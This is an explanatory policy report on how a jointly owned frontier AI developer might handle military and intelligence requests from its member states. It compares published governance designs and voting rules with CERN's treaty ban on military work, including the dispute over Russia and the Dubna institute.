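# Military and intelligence requests to a jointly owned frontier AI developer

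## What a pooled AI body is, and why members would bring it security work

A pooled AI body is an organisation that several states own or govern together and that develops frontier AI on their behalf. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One reason to pool development is the expense. If current trends continue, the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, according to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought. Pooling also gives some control to states that have no frontier developer at home and would otherwise depend on states that do.

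A pooled AI body is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts behind the name. Published designs range from a single world laboratory to a partnership of US allies, one of the four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A regulator is different because it would have no model of its own to lend to an army. The 22 political leaders who called for a new international institution in September 2026 wanted one of this kind, which would set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

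A pooled body usually has five parts. Member states supply money, chips or people. A governing council votes on what the body does, with votes weighted by investment or, as in the satellite organisation Intelsat, by use of the system (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). Staff build and run the models, either directly or through a contracted company. Shared computing is used for training. At least one host state has the offices, staff or computers on its territory and within reach of its law. CERN's founders chose Switzerland for its neutrality (Swissinfo, *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*), and Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) suggested Singapore for similar reasons in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Forethought would spread the data centres across the founding members, with half of the computing in the United States, so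 the body would have several host states.

The nearest real case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched on 2 December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states are preparing a consortium to pool their public computing. The consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory that hires researchers, picks projects and divides the computing time among them. The seven states are considering 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years, or about 11,400 processors running continuously. So far, EFAI is not a frontier developer in the full sense, since it plans to work on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science. Its founders have not yet set the licences for its models and their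 parameters, and those licences will determine whether a defence ministry may simply take and use a model.

### One skill, two uses

A technology is dual-use if it serves both civil and military or intelligence purposes. Many things qualify, including trucks and weather forecasts, but a general AI model is an extreme case. Comparing it with CERN helps show why.

CERN's main machine collides particles, and a defence ministry with a share of the beam time would have very little use for it. The AI model that CERN is planning with the French company Mistral is also specialised. *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* (Marchandon, October 2026) reports that the model, Flare, will learn from billions of simulated collisions instead of text, and will help to reconstruct and identify particles. A general model learns from text and code of every kind, and its skills carry over to whatever task the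 user gives it. The same model can translate trade regulations for an economics ministry or intercepted messages for a spy service, and can sort captured documents as well as a court's.

Software security is the clearest example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent two weeks using such models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform. The teams found several real ones and fixed them. Someone who ran the same search on another organization's network and kept the list of mistakes would have completed the first half of a cyberattack. The two cases require the same skill and differ in who owns the network and what happens to the list. A developer can train a model to refuse requests that look like attacks, but the model will then also refuse some defenders. OpenAI warned its users to expect this with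 its strongest model.

A second difference from an accelerator may matter more: members could take home copies of a trained model, but not a collider. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that trained models are easy to share and that one user's copy takes nothing away from another's. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that a shared developer exists to spread access, but may spread dangerous capabilities by doing so. The paper suggests that the developer might have to exclude states likely to use AI in "non-peaceful ways". Members would then have to agree on the meaning of "peaceful", which some states read as "non-military" and others as "non-aggressive".

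### What the models of 2026 can do

All this matters in practice because the models have become much better at cyber tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in the spring of 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Two years later AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In results that AISI published in May, the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding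 past earlier projections* (2026) reported, after failing it in the first round. Neither simulation had active defenders, so the results don't show how the model would fare against a well-defended network.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and fully carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. In one of OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product. An outside evaluation,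 Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more reserved, finding a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on fully hardened targets.

AISI designed its next simulation, Zero Energy, to be hard. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with endpoint protection, a dedicated workstation for administrators and no planted route in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

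The result has substantial caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) declined to treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. A defence ministry would be more interested in what a trained officer could do with the model. AISI did not measure that, but it said that a human steering the agent could improve the results.

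### Six kinds of request

A security request is a member's request for a defence, intelligence or counterterrorism service from the body. These requests differ most in what the member ends up holding, which determines what the body can still see or stop.

The mildest request is for ordinary access. A defence ministry wants an account like any other ministry's, for translation, procurement papers or checks on its own computers. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and the NCSC, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, describes a close British example, trials of frontier models in cyber defence across government. With ordinary access the body still runs the model, so it can log the use and close the account. But the logs are awkward, because a security service's questions reveal what it is worried about, and the other members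 co-own the systems that store them.

A member may also ask for a model adapted to military data. Developers can do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, so the request need not involve a new frontier training run. For example, a navy might hand over years of classified ship-tracking reports and ask for a version that flags suspicious voyages. The body would then hold secrets, and some of its staff would need clearances. The product's only customer would be military, so the body could no longer argue that it merely supplies a general tool.

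An operation run by the body's own staff goes further, because they would take part in the security work themselves. A government whose power grid is under attack, for example, might ask the body's engineers to find and fix the vulnerabilities. Ho and colleagues list fixing flaws in critical infrastructure among the "protective" uses of a shared developer's models, along with counteracting disinformation campaigns. The state behind such a campaign would probably call counteracting it hostile intelligence work. One version of the MAGIC proposal, in *Taking control* (2023), gives the body a security role from the start by tasking it with preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI.

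A member might also ask for a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer. The member may have a good reason to want one on a closed defence network, since secret material should not travel to a shared data centre. But once the body hands over a copy, it can no longer monitor how the model is used or withdraw it. How useful the copy is depends on how fast others catch up. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the frontier by four to six months, and AISI had put the gap at six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. By that measure, the newest weights give a lead of about half a year. States might still go to great lengths to get them. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers threats of war, or of withholding parts needed to make chips, as ways to get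 weights out of a leading country.

A member that asks for early warning wants to learn what the next model can do before anyone outside does. This involves no use of the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased, and released the model on 3 September. A government that heard in August had a few weeks to patch its systems. AISI already has a standing arrangement in which developers give it access to models before launch. In a pooled body, the order in which members hear is a problem, because attackers working for one member could use the warning to learn what will soon be possible, and for how long it will work, before another member's defenders know what to repair.

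Last, a member may ask the body to deny access to a rival. Access can end abruptly. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. On his account the motive was domestic cybersecurity, and the allies who lost access were collateral damage. Export controls could also be used to cut off a rival deliberately. Some designs include denial from the start. Forethought's, for example, would exclude states that are not "in good standing" from all AI-related trade. Of the six requests, denial is the only one the body could meet without technical work, and it may be the most divisive, particularly if the rival is also a member.

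### How members can press, and when they would press hardest

A member's most obvious means of influence is its vote. Under Forethought's scheme, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Much would therefore depend on whether the council classified a request as major. Giving one member's army a copy of the weights looks like a major decision, but adapting a model for that army might pass as routine.

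Members can also apply pressure less openly, through funding. EFAI's computing is to come as reserved time on public machines, and a state that reserves hours this year can decline to reserve them next year. Governments will also lend EFAI some of its staff and later take them back, and a seconded engineer can pass on a request informally or tell their government what the next model can do. Hausenloy and colleagues would weigh conflicts of interest and security checks when choosing researchers, but they would also weigh national representation, which works against the other two criteria.

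The host state has power that the other members lack, because its law applies to the buildings and the people in them whatever the council has decided. To counter this, Forethought proposes giving the leadership of every founding member a kill switch for the data centres and splitting the encrypted weights among the founders. These measures could stop a host from seizing the project, but they would do much less against a court order to hand over one customer's usage records.

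A member can also threaten to leave. According to Forethought, other countries could try to bring the United States into a joint project by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment, bar their citizens from working on American AI, or start a rival programme. Nothing prevents a member from making the same threats after it joins, although only a few members make equipment that the others cannot do without.

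How hard members press the pooled body for security work will depend on their alternatives. If a state has frontier companies at home, a ministry that the body turns down can go to one of them. Several designs would remove that option. Hausenloy and colleagues want members to prohibit all other training runs above a set amount of computing, and suggested 10^24 operations; Forethought would require the project's approval above 10^27. Under such a ban, the body would be the only lawful source of frontier capability, so its refusal could look like a decision about the member's armed forces. States outside the ban would face no such refusal. An effective ban would also weaken the open-weight alternative, because there would be fewer new frontier models for anyone to catch up with, and a copy of the body's weights would keep its value for longer. A member's threat to leave would become more serious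 too, because leaving to train its own model would break the ban for everybody.

The underlying fear, as Leicht states it, is that if frontier AI is as decisive as some expect, a state either owns a frontier system or is at the mercy of those who do. He is among the critics who dispute the premises. Members also would not depend on the body for all their military AI. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised military AI may need little computing, and Hausenloy and colleagues would not restrict narrow systems, so a member could go on training, for instance, image recognition for its drones. It could not train a general model like the ones that solved Zero Energy, so its defence ministry would have to come to the body for models of that kind.

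## What the proposals for a pooled AI developer say about military use

Four published designs for a pooled developer are detailed enough to check for rules on defence and intelligence use, and none contains one. Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) propose MAGIC, a world monopoly. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European laboratory. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership of US allies. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" includes a draft treaty in plain English. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) Without a rule, a security request goes to whoever decides the questions the founders left open, and that differs between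 designs.

### What each body is for

Hausenloy and colleagues worry about AI systems that escape human control, and mention armed forces only as examples of secrecy. They note that the US military kept the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. In *Taking control*, his later restatement of MAGIC, Andrea Miotti asks for "national-security grade" standards to keep intruders out, with clearances, closed-off facilities and an isolated network. Neither text has a rule on what a member's own security agencies may take from the developer.

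MAGIC promises to share benefits equitably, so a member seeking a military advantage over other members would gain little by requesting help. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific breakthroughs shared with all members, and they imagine the United States and China championing the project together. A result that helped the American navy would therefore also reach the Chinese navy. A member seeking an advantage would still have good reason to oppose the release of anything its rivals could use.

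The harder stage comes once MAGIC has general-purpose systems that it considers controllable. The proposal envisages member states deploying these systems but discusses only how to divide the profits. A state with such a system could run it in its defence ministry. *Taking control* adds a "kill switch" for withdrawing a deployed system in an AI emergency. It isn't clear that a war would count as such an emergency if the system was doing what its operators wanted.

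Petropoulos and colleagues give European security as one reason to build the laboratory. Its mission is to pioneer "the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up "AI applications that enrich society", but they also want it to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one". One of their example programmes would develop AI for cybersecurity, and they accept that someone could turn such advances to "offensive capabilities". To limit this risk, they would place sensitive programmes in an upper security tier, with in-house teams, and give only full members access to that tier's models. They leave open what a full member's army may do with the work. Three of the blueprint's five authors also worked on a later report, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which lists military capabilities among the things that AGI could reshape.

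Belfield is much more open about the military value. Because frontier AI is "significantly more dual-use" than CERN's work, he compares his project to the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme in which the United States and its allies developed the F-35 warplane. Its partners belong to one of three tiers, which reflect how much they paid, how much technology they receive and how early they get access. The United States has first access and "gains the greatest defence benefit overall". Belfield suggests the same pattern for AI.

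He nevertheless ranks the allied project as the most "peaceful" of three options, ahead of a private and a purely national one. By "peaceful" he means that the process of building AI doesn't risk "excessive instability or violent conflict". This definition concerns how other states react to the project and hardly addresses who uses the models. A project could supply every air force in the alliance and still be peaceful in this sense, as long as it didn't provoke a war. This is closer to the "non-aggressive" reading of "peaceful" than to the "non-military" one.

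### Who receives the models, and who decides

The European blueprint has three stages of distribution, depending on how dangerous the models are. At first the laboratory would publish its models openly, so a defence ministry could use them without asking. More dangerous models would be licensed to "qualified firms", which would receive the weights. The laboratory could exclude companies that have worrying ties to untrusted governments or are on European sanctions lists, but the blueprint does not bar arms manufacturers. The laboratory would keep models that raise extreme security concerns on its own systems and sell access to them, and only at this stage could its staff see what a military customer was doing.

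A company could also get involved earlier, because Petropoulos and colleagues would let private firms fund programmes that match their interests in exchange for part of the intellectual property. Their examples of early investors come from industries such as semiconductors and pharmaceuticals, but a defence contractor could use the same route to get a model adapted to its needs.

Belfield describes two ways to distribute a model. Users could send queries to a central service, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed organisations in each country, including "public agencies", which could then fine-tune them. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under the supervision of inspectors. Inspectors from an international AI agency would check for illicit copying and for "some kinds of fine-tuning that would give the model dangerous capabilities".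 The comparison is weak in one respect, because power-station uranium needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a frontier model may already have the skills an army wants when it is distributed.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule for how MAGIC would decide on a request. In Belfield's partnership, the US government would probably decide after notifying or consulting the other partners, who could complain or leave. The European laboratory would have a board of political representatives, with votes partly weighted by investment and a weighted supermajority required for major decisions. Its managers would have full autonomy in day-to-day matters, so a security request that looked routine would go to the Executive Director, whom the board appoints and can replace.

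Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians for the board because, they argue, an appearance of political neutrality would allow "backdoor influence". That is a good argument for requiring members to bring their security requests openly to the board, but the blueprint doesn't require this, so a minister who expects to lose the vote can still take the request to the Executive Director first.

### The draft treaty

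Forethought credits its note to the philosopher William MacAskill, who warns that it is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". But it is the only one of the four designs with anything like treaty language.

The choice of Intelsat as a model helps explain the omission of military use. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) assumes that customers will use AGI mainly for commerce. In its podcast, Forethought describes AGI as commercial infrastructure "rather than a weapon or science project". Forethought's study of Intelsat acknowledges that AGI has "more important military applications" than communication satellites. Even if most use is commercial, a few military customers could cause most of the disputes. MacAskill's draft has no equivalent to the Intelsat treaty's explicit mention of military purposes.

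The closest thing to a limit on military use is one of the project's stated aims, "preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology". "Destructive" would cover a cyberattack that wrecks a power station, and probably guiding a missile, but it would hardly cover translating intercepted messages. "Destabilising" is harder to apply. A model that helps a navy find missile submarines destroys nothing, but the submarines' owner may fear losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. MacAskill doesn't say who would settle disputes over what these terms cover.

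This phrase appears in the note's main text but not in the draft treaty. The treaty's preamble commits the organisation to "safe, secure and beneficial AGI" and defines each adjective. Safe models have passed extensive tests against loss of control and cannot help "rogue actors" with catastrophic plans, such as making new bioweapons. A member's army would not normally count as a rogue actor. Secure models resist theft, even by states, and nobody can realistically modify them to be unsafe. Beneficial models, among other things, improve the "reasoning, decision-making and cooperative ability" of individuals and groups. An intelligence agency could fairly say that a model that helps its analysts does this.

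Under the draft treaty, countries that stay outside the project but keep its rules are "in good standing". They receive "commitments not to use AI, or resulting capabilities, to violate any country's national sovereignty", and not to persecute people on its own soil. These commitments would rule out an AI-assisted invasion but may not rule out spying, since states disagree on whether espionage through computer networks violates sovereignty. The draft also leaves unclear who makes the commitments. If only the organisation does, a member's army could use the model without breaking them.

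It is also unclear whom the promise protects. The words "any country's" suggest that it covers every country, but the promise is listed among benefits that countries not in good standing "do not receive". A country can lose its good standing by training a large model without permission, or through cyberattacks and other aggression against members. There is no matching penalty for a member that attacks an outsider. The victim could complain that the member had broken the promise, but the organisation itself would vote on whether to enforce it.

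Military use could also be restrained by the limits that members would set on the "model spec", the document that lays down how the AI should behave. MacAskill says that these limits should prevent the AI from being "loyal to any single country or any single person". His aim is to stop one government from using the project's AI to take over the world. A defence ministry could reply that its model is no more loyal to it than a translation service is to its users, but this would be much harder to argue for a model that plans one country's military operations.

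### Working out the votes

In Forethought's scheme, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, reflecting its share of the equity. The eight other founders would hold 15% between them: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies and individuals could buy equity but would have no vote.

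The United States would carry an ordinary decision even if every other voter opposed it. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes, so whether the United States could carry one alone depends on how many shares count toward the total, which excludes unsold shares and those held by companies.

| Who votes | Total votes | US share | Does the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
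| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and later investors, if all of these are countries | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All of the above | 100 | 52% | No |

The United States' 52 votes are exactly two thirds of 78, so it loses its solo supermajority once the total exceeds 78. That happens when other countries have bought more than 11 points of the later equity if the reserved 10% doesn't vote, or more than one point if it does. The draft supports either assumption. Votes follow equity and only countries have them, which suggests that countries in good standing vote. But the draft lists "influence over the decisions" as a benefit for members only, and it gives board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, which suggests that they don't.

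The United States would therefore start with two thirds of the votes under either assumption. It would still be restrained by the main text's second condition, which requires two thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, that means six, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight.

This requirement may not be hard to meet for intelligence work. Five of the nine founders are the members of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States and the four English-speaking countries with which it shares intelligence most closely. MacAskill chose them partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. If all five supported a request, they would need only one of the other four founders (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) to agree.

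The draft treaty in the appendix omits the second condition and requires only two thirds of the vote. This may be an oversight, but it would let the United States at first make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Its share of the vote would shrink as other countries bought equity. Once all the equity carried votes, the nine founders would together have 67%, barely enough. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares and one of them dissented, the remaining founders would have about 65% and would need votes from non-founders.

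The supermajority requirement also protects the United States, which has at least 52% of the vote and so can block any major decision. Major decisions include the limits on the model spec and amendments to the treaty. If the founding treaty has no civil-only rule, the other members can't add one later without American consent.

### What counts as deployment

Suppose the US Defense Department asks for a version of an existing model, fine-tuned to find flaws in a foreign army's networks. The main text of the note lists "deployment decisions" as major. Supplying a new version to an army for a new purpose could well be such a decision, and the request would then need approval from six founders. The draft treaty uses a narrower phrase, "when to deploy a model". The United States could argue that the organisation deployed this model months ago and that the Defense Department only wants it adapted,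 as a bank might want for its own work. On that reading, the request is ordinary and the United States can approve it alone.

The draft doesn't specify who would choose between the two readings. It provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI, but has no similar provision for deciding whether a request is major. The treaty leaves "all other decisions" to a simple majority. Taken literally, that includes this one, so the United States could classify the request as well as approve it.

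The same exercise works for the other kinds of request, using the treaty's list of major decisions.

| Request | Closest item on the list | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access for a defence ministry | None, once the model is on sale | Ordinary |
| A model adapted to military data | "When to deploy a model" | Open to dispute |
| An operation by the body's own staff | None | Ordinary |
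| A copy of the weights | "When to release the weights of a model" | Probably major, unless "release" means only publication |
| Early warning of what the next model can do | None | Ordinary |
| Denying access to a rival outside the project | Whether a non-member is in good standing | Major |

The United States could approve on its own either selling an account or sending the body's engineers into a member's cyber conflict. This is odd, because sending engineers would involve the other members much more deeply. The copy of the weights has the best protection. If splitting the encrypted weights proves technically feasible, nobody could decrypt them without the agreement of two thirds of the founders, even if the United States won an argument about the meaning of "release".

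The founders' kill switches would be of little use in these cases, because a founder that used one to protest against a navy contract would also cut off hospitals and banks. The simplest remedy would be to add defence and intelligence use to the list of major decisions. But MacAskill's proposal gives the United States control of most decisions so that it will agree to join, and each item added to the list would reduce that control.

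### Whether pooling reduces the pressure for military AI

MacAskill lists "less competitive pressure to develop dangerous military applications" among the advantages of a joint project over one that the United States runs alone. He reasons that countries that pool their resources may get further ahead of their competitors, and that a developer with a long lead can safely leave some weapons unbuilt. He also hopes that a monopoly would let the project favour uses with less military value and ban some especially dangerous ones. Belfield similarly argues that a clear lead would reduce the pressure to race and leave more time for security and testing.

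The allies control much of the chip supply chain, so the first step is plausible but not certain. In the same comparison, MacAskill lists the risk that a joint project would be more bureaucratic and fall behind competitors. If it fell behind, the pressure to build weapons quickly would increase.

Belfield accepts that adversaries could feel threatened by the project, and thinks that a state with no hope of catching up could submit, negotiate or threaten to escalate, possibly with cyberattacks, blockades or strikes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a "Geopolitics Division" with plans for responding to threats of military action, the theft of model weights and the discovery that an adversary is building AGI. A project facing such threats would probably ask its members' armed forces for protection, which could ask to use its models in return.

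Belfield's best reply is that one leader can plan a first strike in secret, but would find it hard to bring several allies and companies into the plan without someone leaking or objecting. Members of a joint project would also have to tell each other when a large training run will happen and how much computing it will use, and could share some of this with adversaries to reassure them. This is an advantage over a national project, but it works better for training than for use. A new training run is hard to hide from partners who help pay for it, but an air force that already has a licensed copy of the weights can start using it for targeting without a new run.

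The same distinction limits MacAskill's claim, which is about pressure to *develop* military applications. Much of the development of a general model is finished before any army asks for it. A member may request only access or a modest adaptation, and a lead over foreign competitors gives it no reason to hold back. If anything, the lead that is supposed to make restraint easier makes the model more valuable to the member's army. Belfield sees a benefit in the United States and its allies being the first to gain "economic and strategic advantage" from the technology.

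Pressure can also come from a developer's own government. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Fried describes the 2026 confrontation between Anthropic and the US Department of War over the military use of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic was among the leading developers at the time, but that did not protect it from the demand, which competition with foreign states may have intensified. In a pooled project the company would have less power to refuse, because under MacAskill's treaty the organisation owns the models and the company is only a contractor. The members would decide instead, which on ordinary questions means the government making the request.

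## CERN: a treaty ban on military work

CERN has a rule against military work, which the AI designs lack. Under Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The treaty came into force in 1954 with twelve founding members, and a 1971 revision left this wording unchanged.

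### What the founders and the United States wanted

In 1950, nuclear physics still meant bombs and power reactors as much as basic research, and European scientists feared that the United States would obstruct a joint laboratory. The American physicist Isidor Rabi reassured them that June at a UNESCO conference in Florence. With the State Department's authorisation, he proposed that Western European countries pool their money to build research machines that none could afford alone. In *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004), the historian Krige argues that the plan served American aims as well as European ones. Schopper, a former head of the laboratory, objects in *CERN's Early History Revisited* (2005) that Rabi essentially summarised two earlier European initiatives. Krige replied that he had wanted to show Rabi's foreign-policy agenda, and that other people deserved credit too.

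Rabi's model was Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that nine universities had set up together, with both a particle accelerator and a nuclear reactor. Rabi wanted the Europeans to copy its organisation but leave out the reactor, because he expected that governments would not share anything connected with atomic power. Each would put its national interest first and try to protect its own nuclear dealings with Washington. An accelerator would rebuild European physics without directly adding to anyone's industrial or military strength. The founders therefore avoided much of the military problem by choosing an accelerator, before they had a treaty clause to deal with the rest.

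Leaving out the reactor also made it easier to include West Germany. Since 1946, Allied law had barred German scientists from reactor construction and applied nuclear physics. Krige's *Isidor I Rabi and CERN* presents including the Germans as Rabi's main motive. Membership would let German physicists return to major research while limiting them to non-military work.

The United States also had military reasons to want a European laboratory that did no military work. It expected to gain from research that it did not control. President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. Europeans could continue basic research in the meantime, and Americans could read it. In 1952 the director of the US National Science Foundation told a government commission that radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft all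 rested on foreign discoveries that had been readily available to the country. According to Krige, CERN could also serve as a base for informal scientific intelligence, because American visitors would learn what their foreign colleagues could do. He concedes that this may sound "excessively conspiratorial".

### How the ban and the duty to publish work together

CERN's ban on military work and its duty to publish together leave members no private military advantage to ask for. With the ban alone, CERN could still have done secret research that was civil in purpose but useful to an army, and members would have competed for early access to it. A duty to publish alone would have let a defence ministry commission military research at common expense, as long as it didn't mind its enemies reading the results. Under both rules, no member can order military research, and anything useful to an army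 that CERN discovers by accident reaches the member's rivals at the same time.

CERN's treaty doesn't stop armed forces from using its physics, and some are better placed to use it than others. Open publication suits a country that is good at applying discoveries, and a State Department panel that included Rabi thought in 1950 that this was America's particular strength.

Other articles of the convention protect the ban. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and each member has one vote however much it pays. An amendment needs written acceptance from every member, so a single state can block a change to the ban. In MacAskill's draft treaty for an AI project, by contrast, two thirds of the votes could change the terms. CERN's members imposed less openness on themselves than on the laboratory. They may withhold any information they think would harm their security if shared, so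 a member's weapons laboratory can read everything CERN publishes without sharing its own work in return.

### Partners that also do weapons work

About 12,000 outside researchers take part in CERN's projects. Most work for institutes in the member states, and some of these institutes also do military research. France's atomic energy commission, for example, has a separate division for nuclear weapons. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, writes that CERN will work with an institute's civilian groups if a fence across the campus separates them from the military ones. His account appears in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), a collection that argues for keeping civil clauses, which commit institutions to doing only civilian research.

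Ellis recalls a visit during which partnership talks ended because the hosts had mentioned their work on military lasers. In another case, CERN dropped a prospective partner after finding that it worked on ballistic missiles. He names neither institute, so his examples are hard to check. He also admits that CERN can hardly monitor whether every visiting scientist respects its peaceful mission. Countries outside CERN that sign cooperation agreements promise to use the results only for non-military purposes. But the results are public, so a weapons laboratory that has made no such promise can use them too.

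Publication also does not address what researchers learn by taking part. A physicist who spends years on CERN's detectors and computing systems takes home skills that journal articles can't fully convey, and may later use them for a different employer. This transfer of skills became a central issue in the dispute over Russia.

### Russia and the Dubna institute

Russia was an observer at CERN and never a member. Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, an international organisation with its own member states and a separate agreement with CERN. The CERN Council, in which the member states vote, took its decisions in stages, according to CERN's *Decision-making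 in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), CERN (2023) and Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*.

| Date | Council decision |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | Suspends Russia's observer status and rules out new collaborations with Russian institutions |
| 25 March 2022 | Endorses a halt to exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia, Belarus and Dubna; suspends Dubna's observer status |
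| 16 June 2022 | States its intention to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse; postpones a decision on Dubna |
| 15 December 2023 | Ends cooperation with Belarus from 27 June 2024 and with Russia from 30 November 2024 |
| June 2024 | Does not reach the two-thirds majority needed to exclude Dubna |

In its June 2022 resolution, the Council quoted the ban on military work and argued that aggression by one country against another "runs against the values for which the Organization stands". It did not accuse Russian physicists of doing military work at CERN. The Council went further than Article II requires, because the article restricts what CERN does and does not mention a partner country's wars.

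The cut-off applied to institutions, so Russian scientists employed elsewhere could stay. The Moscow Times (2024) reported a CERN spokesman's estimate that around 90 had moved to other laboratories and would be able to continue.

CERN's agreements renew automatically for five years unless one side gives notice, which helped Dubna. According to Swissinfo, many countries abstained in June 2024 and only Hungary clearly opposed excluding Dubna. Hungary's delegate said the issue was continuing a research collaboration that worked well. The convention requires two thirds of *all* member states to approve cooperation with another organisation. If ending cooperation required the same majority, each abstention had the same effect as a vote to keep Dubna. The agreement now runs until January 2030, with the March 2022 restrictions still in place.

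*Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the Dubna institute. Hryn'ova is a Ukrainian-born particle physicist at the French research agency CNRS. The institute's charter limits its results to peaceful purposes, but the town of Dubna also contains the design bureau and the factory behind the Kh-101 cruise missile. A Kh-101 hit a children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. Hryn'ova describes training programmes and joint projects that link the institute to these enterprises. She also argues that the institute is international mostly in form, since Russia pays over 80% of its budget and Russians make up 93% of its staff. In November 2025, 244 of the institute's researchers and their family members still had access to CERN's sites, and another 80 researchers had access to CERN's computing.

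She is most worried about access and skills. She writes that scientists who take part in CERN projects also work on Dubna's projects with arms companies and the Russian security service, and that a worldwide computing grid for CERN's data lets enterprises in the town run large calculations on machines abroad. Her sources are mainly public research plans, annual reports and sanctions databases, which are good evidence that the institutions work together but weaker evidence that anything learned at CERN has improved a missile. She herself concludes that technologies "could be transferred".

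Ukraine imposed sanctions on the institute in August 2025, but its partners did not follow, according to ZN.UA's *A Quiet Rehabilitation*. In September 2026 a Russian drone hit the headquarters of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences in Kyiv, killing two people. The following month two Ukrainian ministries asked scientists abroad to suspend joint projects with researchers from Russian institutions, according to LB.ua's *Міністерство освіти закликало міжнародну наукову спільноту відмовитись від співпраці з росіянами* (2026). CERN's spokesman had said in response to earlier criticism that all its collaborations are peaceful and its relations with Dubna are now symbolic.

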